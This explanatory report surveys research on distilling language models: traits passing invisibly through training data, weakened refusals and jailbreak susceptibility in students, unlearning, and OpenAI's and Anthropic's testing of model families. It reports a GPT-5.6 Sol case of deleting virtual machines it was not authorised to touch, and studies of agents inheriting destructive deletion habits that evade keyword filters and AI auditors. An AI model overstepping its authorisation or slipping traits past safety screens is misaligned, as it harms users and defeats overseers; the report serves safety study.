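With on-policy distillation, by contrast, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in one set of comparisons pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. The training text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities at each position covered every token, including animal names. In a related test, Tang and colleagues left animal names out when comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities. Transfer from Pythia-160M to the 410M version almost disappeared, while a smaller effect remained between copies of the same model. Much of the transfer between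 different models was therefore visible in the probabilities but not in the text.

More data can also overcome a mismatch between teacher and student. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher instructed to call itself GPT. After training on 100,000 of its answers, none of which included the name, a student from Google's Gemma family ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

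### Harmful traits in ordinary answers

Companies rarely distil models using number sequences. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used everyday requests for advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries. The teachers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B that became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful answers in one narrow field, such as medical advice. The students were fresh copies of the same model. When the teacher wrote the text, another AI model removed misaligned answers before the student was trained on it. The table gives the share of test answers that were coherent but misaligned.

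| Model | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Original Llama | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teachers | 83.3% |
| Students trained on the teachers' text | 57.6% |
| Students trained on the text and the teachers' probabilities | 71.5% |
| Students trained on-policy | 67.2% |

These rates are much higher than the 10% from number sequences, probably because a model has more room to express harmful tendencies in advice than in a list of numbers. The rates fell to between 24% and 32% when mathematics problems replaced everyday requests. Another variant used the mathematics dataset's own reference solutions instead of answers written by the teacher. The teacher supplied only its probabilities for each token of those solutions. The students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, and nobody could have found the cause by reading the training text.

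Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kinds of misalignment pass to the student, while the data control how much. This transfer can also help developers, because when the researchers trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought the students' behaviour back close to that of the original model.

Ordinary answers can also pass a trait to a model from a different family. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept a risk to people to reach a goal. Both answered the same science and general reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests or refusals. They then tested students trained on these answers on workplace dilemmas. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful option 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious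 teacher, and 28.1% after learning from the less cautious one. Teachers based on a Mistral model had weaker and less consistent effects.

Students of the two teachers did not differ consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests. Standard tests of refusals, which the next section covers, would therefore have missed the change.

### Agents that learn to delete

An agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which the right answer was to delete a file or an account. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including "delete", "remove", "wipe" and "clean",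 and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or do something reversible like archiving it. In a second test, the student could look up information first, and the software carried out its actions. Two control students learned from teachers without the deletion habit.

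| Model | Destructive first choice (%) | Episodes ending in destruction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 33.9 |

The controls matter because distillation itself made students act more hastily. The teachers wrote very short plans, and students that copied this style sometimes chose a destructive action first. That effect largely disappeared once the students could investigate, but the effect of the deletion habit did not. The size of this effect is uncertain. Students from three training runs chose a destructive action first 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time, and a test in a more realistic command-line environment found only two cases in 26, too few to distinguish from chance.

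Cleaning the records more thoroughly did not help. An AI auditor told to flag any hint of destruction removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate of destructive first choices afterwards was 41.8%. The abstract concludes that explicit data sanitation is "therefore insufficient as a defense".

The filter may even have helped pass on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so which tasks remained could reflect the habit. An auditor who checks one plan at a time cannot see such a pattern. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the plans and the habit was still passed on.

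### Filtering, rewriting and other defences

Filters still help against harmful content that a reader or program can recognise, but a trait may have no recognisable form in the data. Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

Rewriting the teacher's answers does not reliably remove the signal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that traits have survived faithful paraphrases, and even text that contradicted them. Tang and Yen had other models rewrite their teachers' answers, and the students of the two teachers still differed. They had more success with divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would have written different words, which made up about 2% of the text. Leaving these tokens out of training cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23 to 10 percentage points,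 but only from 28 to 20 for Qwen2.5 students. This method also requires a second teacher with the opposite trait, which a developer looking for an unknown trait will not have.

Another option is to keep the student close to its original behaviour during training. Kitkana and Arora tested a restraint that starts strong and is then relaxed. The student learned more slowly, but its final accuracy on the digits was still 49%, compared with 55% without the restraint. Feng and colleagues found that several standard restraints strengthened the transfer of hidden preferences. They suspect that restraints push the student towards simple solutions, and that learning to like cats is a simpler way to fit the teacher's numbers than memorising them.

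Defences aimed at a particular trait can work better. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited how far training could move a student along a known direction in its activations. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. The method requires knowing which trait to guard against. STIFLE, introduced in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), does not. So far its developers have tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B with a small LoRA. It also relies on the trait showing up consistently across tasks, so it may miss a habit that appears only in special circumstances.

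Correcting the student afterwards also works only partly. Tang and Yen gave their students safety training based on pairs of better and worse answers. Granite students became much more cautious, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than the student of the unmodified teacher (65.5% against 72.5%).

### Distilling within one model family

A company that distils its own models may still need to worry about hidden traits, even though it usually controls the teacher, the data and the student. It is the most likely to meet the theorem's condition that teacher and student have a common starting point. They have one when a developer merges specialist teachers into a student with the same base model, or restores lost skills by distilling from an earlier version. A student made by pruning its teacher also begins with some of the teacher's parameters.

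The small and large models in a commercial family are a less clear case. They may share a name and much of their training data, but models of different sizes cannot have identical parameters, and Qwen3's small models were pretrained separately. The results for the two sizes of Pythia suggest that a student of a different size from its teacher would pick up less from the teacher's text alone. On-policy distillation also gives the student the teacher's probabilities, which can carry a trait between sizes.

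The trait may be one that nobody planted. For example, a coding specialist might learn to pass tests by cheating during reinforcement learning. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing examples of such cheating from the training data did not remove the misalignment that followed. If the developer distils this specialist on unrelated, harmless prompts, the specialist's tendencies could reach the merged model.

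Testing the teacher first is worthwhile because an aligned teacher is the best protection available, but the student must be tested too. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the preference had appeared in the teachers' own training documents. Results also vary between runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% for the agents, so a developer that retrains a student has to test it again.

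Whether a test reveals an inherited trait also depends on how the student is prompted. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. In one comparison, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without one. A developer therefore needs to test a student with both the training system prompt and the ones its customers will use. Feng and colleagues found students that gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked directly, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. Agents should likewise be tested in ambiguous situations. Dang and colleagues' students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything, so a test with clear prohibitions would have made them look safe.

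Rare habits also take many tests to detect. If a student takes a destructive action in 2% of ambiguous tasks, a test of 20 tasks has a 67% chance of missing it (0.98²⁰), and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 150 tasks. The developer also needs a comparison, such as a student trained the same way by a teacher known to lack the habit. Without one, the developer could mistake a general effect of distillation, like the haste of the control agents, for something inherited from the teacher.

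## Experiments on whether safeguards and dangerous skills carry over

Subliminal learning concerns traits that nobody can see in the training text. Most safety tests look at more obvious behaviour, namely whether a model will help with a dangerous request and how useful its help would be. The results depend on three things, and distillation can affect each one differently.

- Refusals can pass from teacher to student, but a student may also lose ones it already had or never acquire any.
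- Dangerous knowledge makes a model's help useful once it stops refusing. Much of it comes from pretraining, and a teacher's text can add to it.
- External safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, never pass to a student, because they run outside the model. Whoever runs the student has to build new ones.

### Refusals before and after distillation

The best-studied students are the six that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning traces. Their training data was mostly mathematics and code, with no separate category for safety. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a safety training stage for R1 that used a reward model built from 106,000 prompts. DeepSeek documents no such stage for the students. R1's safety training came in its last round of reinforcement learning, after an earlier version of the model had written the traces, so the students could not have learned from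 it.

The 70-billion-parameter student allows the cleanest comparison because it started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on four sets of harmful tasks. The table shows how often each model gave no help or, in the phishing test, never attempted the attack.

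| Test | Tasks | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | 70B student (%) | R1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 5,694 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 500 | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama on every test. On the first two it was also less safe than R1, so it can't simply have copied R1's level of safety. Zhou, Liu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made Llama less likely to refuse harmful requests, an effect earlier research had also found.

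The student's harmful answers were also more useful to an attacker. In the phishing test, an AI grader scored the student's manipulation skills at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama. Yet the student was no better at recognising harmless requests. It fully answered 94.8% of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 96.8% for Llama, a difference of five questions.

Results in Chinese were more mixed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues compared all six students with the chat versions of the models they came from in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). The average refusal rate for risky questions barely changed, from 60.65% for the chat versions to 59.36% for the students. The rate of harmful answers fell from 5.58% to 3.13%, but more than half of that fall came from the smallest model, whose chat version had given harmful answers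 15.8% of the time. The chat versions of the 14B and 32B Qwen models gave no harmful answers, while their students gave them 1.3% and 0.9% of the time.

However, comparisons with chat versions can't always show whether distillation removed safeguards, because DeepSeek started most of the students from base models, which had never learned the chat versions' refusals. For those students, the figures compare two ways of post-training the same base model. The 70B pair doesn't have this problem. In Chinese, its student was slightly safer than Llama, refusing 55.1% of risky questions against Llama's 52.5% and giving half as many harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues think the Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data made up for Llama's limited exposure to the language. A safety test in one language can evidently give the wrong impression of distillation's effect in another.

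Some of the students were also easier to manipulate. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families and ranked the R1 students among the three most vulnerable families. With added text that encouraged the model to comply, harmful requests on one test succeeded 7.9% of the time with the 70B Llama model and 58.6% of the time with the R1 student built from it. But two Qwen students resisted this kind of attack better than their starting models. The scoring was strict on reasoning models, because harmful content in the reasoning counted as a failure even if the model refused in its final answer.

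The students' refusals may be easy to disrupt because so little text determines them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that, for some prompts, the 8B Llama student's choice between refusing and complying depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually.

### Teaching students to refuse

Developers can add refusals afterwards, but the student may lose some reasoning ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. One dataset put a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, and the other used long reasoning written for each request. Fine-tuning one of the models took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 test questions and of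 correct answers on GPQA, the science test.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, short reasoning | Harmful, long reasoning | GPQA, before | GPQA, short reasoning | GPQA, long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.6 |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 |

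Alibaba's chat version of the 32B Qwen model gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time and scored 40.4% on GPQA. Huang and colleagues treat it as the starting point for all three models, but DeepSeek trained its student from the base version. The difference between the chat version's 16.7% and the student's 50.7% therefore does not measure how much safety the student lost in distillation.

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered GPQA scores by 15 to 23 points. DeepSeek's student fell level with the chat version, losing all it had gained in science over that model. Training on short examples may have led the models to reason less on every question. Refusals with long reasoning lowered scores by only 1 to 8 points, but all three models still gave many harmful answers. A low rate of harmful answers is not enough to show good judgement, since a model that refused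 every request would have a rate of zero.

A mixture of safety and reasoning examples seems to work better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the R1 students on about 50,000 examples of both kinds. The average refusal rate rose from 59.36% to 66.92%, and harmful answers fell from 3.13% to 1.55%. No student lost more than 3.1 points on MATH-500 or 4.1 on programming, and the 14B student gained 5 points on GPQA. These students already gave few harmful answers on this test before the fine-tuning, so the result does not show that the same mixture would fix the much higher rates that Huang and colleagues measured.

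The quality of the safety examples also matters. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on R1's safe answers to harmful requests still produced harmful answers. R1's final answers were safe, but its reasoning often had faults that the students learned, such as wavering over whether to comply. Removing every faulty example would have left only 6.6% of the data, so it is more efficient to get better reasoning from the teacher in the first place.

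Training a model on a teacher's safe answers can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested this training on three small models as a defence against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. All three became easier to jailbreak. When the training data contained only simple refusals, two of the three became harder to jailbreak than before training, but all three still got worse at school arithmetic.

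Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce this loss. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's student lost only one point with the long refusals because another R1 student had written them, so they resembled its earlier training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, such as freezing, during safety training, the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on reasoning about safety, then using reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards on moderately difficult examples.

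### Open-weight models accused of copying

The Chinese models whose developers allegedly copied Claude or GPT models might also have weak refusals. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or attempting offensive cyber operations.

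Kimi K3 was less capable than the leading US models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In 41 tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so in 20 tasks on average. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that had no active defenders.

The two institutes switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results can't show whether Kimi K3 refuses less than the versions customers use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap in cyber skills. The institutes did not test this, and a difference in Moonshot's own training could also explain the gap.

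Weak refusals also don't show that a developer distilled its model. *RefusalBench* tests how models respond to requests about biological research. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, refused 91% of the harmless requests, while Grok 4.20 refused 3%. Both models reliably refused the clearly dangerous ones. Moonshot has released one model that is far too cautious about biology and another that will attempt cyberattacks. Its post-training choices could explain both, whether or not it copied from Claude.

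Broader comparisons have the same problem. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in security as well as performance. That result reflects everything the companies did differently, from training data to the amount of safety work. Even the comparisons of the R1 students lack a control, such as a second copy of the starting model fine-tuned on a similar amount of text from another source.

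### Where a student's dangerous knowledge comes from

A student model may have dangerous skills before it is trained on any of its teacher's text. Alibaba and Meta had pretrained the R1 students on trillions of tokens, and further training on mathematics and code probably would not erase what they had learned about chemistry or hacking.

A teacher model can also pass dangerous skills to its student. In OpenAI's experiment, a student trained on exact reasoning traces became better at exploiting software flaws than one trained on summaries. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that even harmless answers from a safeguarded model can make an open model better at harmful tasks.

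### Distillation after unlearning

Under the right conditions, distillation can instead keep a dangerous skill from passing to the new model. Developers sometimes try to remove a skill through unlearning, further training meant to make a model bad at one thing while keeping its other abilities. The usual methods hide the skill without removing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that distilling the model after unlearning makes the skill much harder to recover.

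The researchers used harmless skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones. A model with about 100 million parameters learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each, and the researchers tried to remove its Korean. A second model, with about 300 million parameters, learned arithmetic, and they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Their first experiment tested whether training a model to behave as if it lacks a skill removes the skill. They trained a model on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as this English-only model on English and Korean text. The two models then behaved almost identically. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned to match the same probabilities, learned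 Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An evaluation based only on a model's answers would miss this difference.

A developer who wants to remove a skill will not normally have a model that never learned it. The main experiment therefore used a teacher that had unlearned the skill:

1. Lee and colleagues used a standard unlearning method to suppress the skill. One method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.
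2. They used the suppressed model as the teacher for a student of the same design with random initial parameters. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the original pretraining data.
3. They fine-tuned both models on the forbidden skill for 500 steps, tried ten learning rates, and recorded the best result an attacker could have achieved.

The pretraining data in step 2 still included Korean. The student learned little from it because it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, which unlearning had made nearly useless for Korean text. Ordinary next-token training on the same documents would have taught the student Korean, so the method depends on white-box distillation.

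In step 3, the attack quickly restored the suppressed model's Korean using only about 8 million tokens, 0.4% as many as the model's pretraining. The distilled student relearned Korean far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without any Korean. Still, anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model Korean from scratch. Distillation removes the attacker's head start, and even perfect filtering of the pretraining data could do no more than that.

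### The cost of removing a skill

A student with random parameters has to learn everything again. In these experiments, distillation took as many training steps as the original pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a variant called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. If θ is a parameter of the suppressed model and N is random noise, the student's initial parameter is

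θ_student = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here α controls how much of the old parameter to replace, and β controls the size of the noise. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. A higher α destroys more of the hidden skill, but also more of the useful knowledge, which the student then has to relearn.

At its strongest setting, UNDO made the skill as hard to relearn as retraining a model from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

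The results were weaker for skills that matter in practice. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25. At α = 0.6, the setting used in most of the earlier comparisons, it fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off between safety and ability.

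Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of repair training. At α = 0.6, their small models had needed 20% to 35% of the original pretraining data to recover. Gemma received 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the data Google had used. The explanation is plausible but needs testing at a much larger scale. Dangerous knowledge may also be harder to separate from useful knowledge than Korean is from English, because much of what is known about biology and computer security is both useful and dangerous.

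### When distillation weakens safety and when it helps

Refusals are most at risk when a developer takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it on reasoning traces without good safety examples. A safer teacher helps only if it receives safety training before it writes the students' training text, and if that text or the teacher's probabilities reflect that safety training. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, for instance, misaligned student models returned almost to normal after learning from an aligned teacher.

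Distillation can remove dangerous knowledge only if the teacher has unlearned the skill, the student starts from random or heavily damaged parameters, and the developer has the teacher's probabilities on a large amount of text. Companies that distil their own models during pretraining can meet all three conditions, and if they were going to distil anyway, unlearning first adds little to the cost. An outsider who fine-tunes an open model on text from Claude or GPT meets none of them, so the open model keeps its dangerous knowledge and may learn more from the teacher.

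The order of training also matters when one company trains both the teacher and the student. The company has to do the unlearning before distillation and then train the student to refuse dangerous requests, because a student that lacks one dangerous skill may still use another when asked. Later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals.

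## Testing and release of the GPT-5.6 and Claude model families

A company that distils its own models has to decide which of the teacher's tests to repeat on the student. The same question arises for any smaller model, distilled or not. OpenAI faced it in July 2026, when it released the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol with the cheaper Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the training of all three together and does not mention distillation, so Terra and Luna may not be students of Sol.

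### Why OpenAI rated all three models High

OpenAI rates its models against two thresholds, High and Critical, under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. In biology and chemistry, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or do all the engineering without human help. In cybersecurity, a High model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working exploits for them on its own, or carry out new kinds of attack when told only the goal.

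OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in both fields and Critical in neither. It had never before given a High rating to a smaller, faster member of one of its model families.

For biology, OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, which it considers a major obstacle for novices. It based the thresholds on how human experts performed.

| Test | Questions | Threshold (%) | Best of the three models (%) |
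| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 350 | 31 | Sol, 55.5 |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 108 | 54 | Sol, 43.5 |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 60 | 80 | Terra, 84.1 |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4 | Sol, 48.0 |

Scores exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI rated all three models High as a precaution. It acknowledged that two of the tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and that studies of people working in real laboratories might change the rating.

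Terra ranked first on the third test, but the scoring counts every refusal as a correct answer. The threshold is equivalent to 48 questions out of 60, and Terra beat it by only two or three questions. The result shows that a cheaper model can be close to the flagship in a dangerous field, but not that Terra knows more than Sol.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI tested the models on 63 public hacking challenges, chosen because an earlier model rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7%. Terra scored lower but still above GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. All three passed the High threshold. The ranking was similar on ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

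### Tests that only Sol received

OpenAI tested all three models against the High thresholds. It tested Sol against the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and applied the result to the other two.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies to harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overwriting a user's data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control over its own reasoning text | Yes | Yes | No |
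| Search for Critical cyber ability | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated deployment | Yes | No | No |
| Outside evaluations of ability and alignment | Yes | No | No |

In VulnLMP, the test for Critical ability, Sol looked for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software such as web browsers. It worked for days at a time with a large computing budget, and separate software checked its claims. Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. According to OpenAI, the main problem was Sol's poor judgement about which leads deserved more work.

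OpenAI reasoned that Terra and Luna could not be Critical if Sol was not, because they were smaller and had done worse on tests such as the hacking challenges. This is reasonable, since to reach the threshold Terra would have had to be better than Sol at the hardest part of the task while being worse at the easier parts. But the hacking challenges are weak evidence, and ExploitGym is better, because a model that scores 96.7% on the challenges is too close to the maximum for them to measure how far ahead it is.

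In simulated deployment, OpenAI takes users' real conversations with GPT-5.5 and has the new model write the last reply. An automatic grader then estimates how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI did the same with its staff's coding sessions, using simulated tools. Seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, were rare but more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. In one real case, a staff member authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. No simulated deployment forecast exists for Terra or Luna.

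The outside evaluators also concentrated on Sol. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tested Sol's knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability. Apollo Research looked for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for several kinds of risk. AISI found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

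OpenAI monitors conversations with Sol, Terra and Luna in two stages. A fast classifier looks for dangerous topics, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the reply. Only Sol and Terra have an additional system that reads the model's internal activations as it writes and pauses the reply if they suggest harmful content. OpenAI has to train this system separately for each model because each has its own activation patterns. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities.

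### Astra and the cheaper models that followed

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in stages. At the US government's request, it limited access to a small group of trusted partners in June, before general release on 9 July. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent internal tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in its next flagship, the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first, and to more defenders later.

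OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating when Astra came out on 3 September. The rating meant that OpenAI could not reuse its argument about Terra and Luna. A weaker model probably falls below a threshold if the flagship does, but when the flagship is above it, the weaker model could be on either side, so the developer has to test it or assume that it is above the threshold too.

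OpenAI did publish documents about the smaller GPT-6 models. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company trained both with methods similar to Astra's, which neither confirms nor rules out distillation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the updated versions released in October, covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, factual errors, obedience to restrictions and deception. Later that month, OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to Astra's card instead of a separate card. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same topics and adds a test of whether the model resists exploiting a planted temptation while it works on difficult hacking problems. Astra had also taken that test, but the Sol and Luna card does not list it with its other tests of obedience.

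In November, OpenAI covered GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in one card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the card at length, reports that both models are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Only Astra is rated High in AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research. A single rating for a whole family would therefore be misleading, because a cheaper model can match its flagship's rating in one field and fall below it in another.

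The first Critical rating for a cheaper model came 75 days after the first for a flagship. Outside testing has not kept up. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute tested both Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber safeguards switched off, and both Astra models succeeded. The tests did not include GPT-6.2 Sol.

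### Anthropic's and Google's families

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. In June, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, using about a third as many output tokens. By July, anyone could use Sol with OpenAI's safeguards in place. At least on this benchmark, withholding Mythos Preview kept that level of skill from the public for about three months.

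Anthropic later found a way to vary access to models of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, are one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations that work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Because both versions have the same parameters, tests of what the model can do apply to both, and only the safeguards need separate tests. A distilled model has its own parameters, so it needs its own capability tests.

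Anthropic's smaller models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, are separate models. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, is the clearest example of a small model being released under less strict safeguards. Anthropic reported in the launch announcement that tests of Haiku itself had found only limited risk that it would help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore applied its second safety level, ASL-2, instead of the stricter ASL-3 that covered the larger Sonnet 4.5. Haiku also misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's automated alignment tests.

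Haiku 4.5 is now several generations old, and small models have since become far more capable. OpenAI rated even Luna as High, which suggests that developers will find it harder to justify lighter safeguards for their cheapest models. What readers can learn about these models also depends on how much each company publishes. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's card lacked many things that Anthropic's cards include.

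Google's Flash models raise a different problem, because some come out while the latest Pro model is still delayed. There are then no published tests of the Pro model to rely on when assessing the Flash model. Google may have tested the teacher internally, but outsiders cannot compare the two.

### The argument from a safe teacher

A developer who infers that a student model is safe because it is weaker than a teacher that tested below a danger threshold is making four assumptions. These are that the student has no dangerous skill greater than the teacher's, that testers tried as hard to bring out the student's abilities as the teacher's, that the student behaves like the teacher, and that people will not use it in riskier ways. Each assumption can be false even if the others are true.

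### A weaker model with a stronger skill

A student model that does worse on average usually does worse at most things, as the ranking on ExploitGym shows. But GPT-6.2 Sol almost matches GPT-6.2 Astra on one programming test, though it trails on a broad index of ability. Programming is close to hacking, so the gap in dangerous skill may be much smaller than the overall gap.

A student can also outperform its teacher in a particular field. Developers may give it extra reinforcement learning in coding after distillation, or merge the skills of several specialist models, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V4. The student may also have been pretrained on newer data. A company that wants to rely on the teacher's results should at least compare the two models on the dangerous skill in question, using a test hard enough to reveal any difference between them.

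The necessary precision depends on how close the teacher came to the threshold. In one of OpenAI's tests for Critical biological ability, a model predicts which engineered virus shells will assemble properly. Sol scored 0.529, GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, and the threshold is 0.600. A student would have to improve on Sol by 0.071 to reach it, which is a comfortable margin given that the score changed by only 0.001 from one flagship to the next. VulnLMP gives no comparable number, because the crucial result is whether the model produced a working exploit, and Sol had completed some of the steps towards one.

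### Testing the student as thoroughly

Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. They may give the model better tools, more time to reason, many attempts, or fine-tuning that stops it refusing. OpenAI treats its own test results as a lower bound on what its models can do, because further elicitation could always reveal greater ability.

Sol received by far the most testing. SecureBio tested a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer trained refusals, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. VulnLMP ran many lines of investigation at once for days. A student model tested once with short answers would look much weaker than an equally capable teacher tested in this way.

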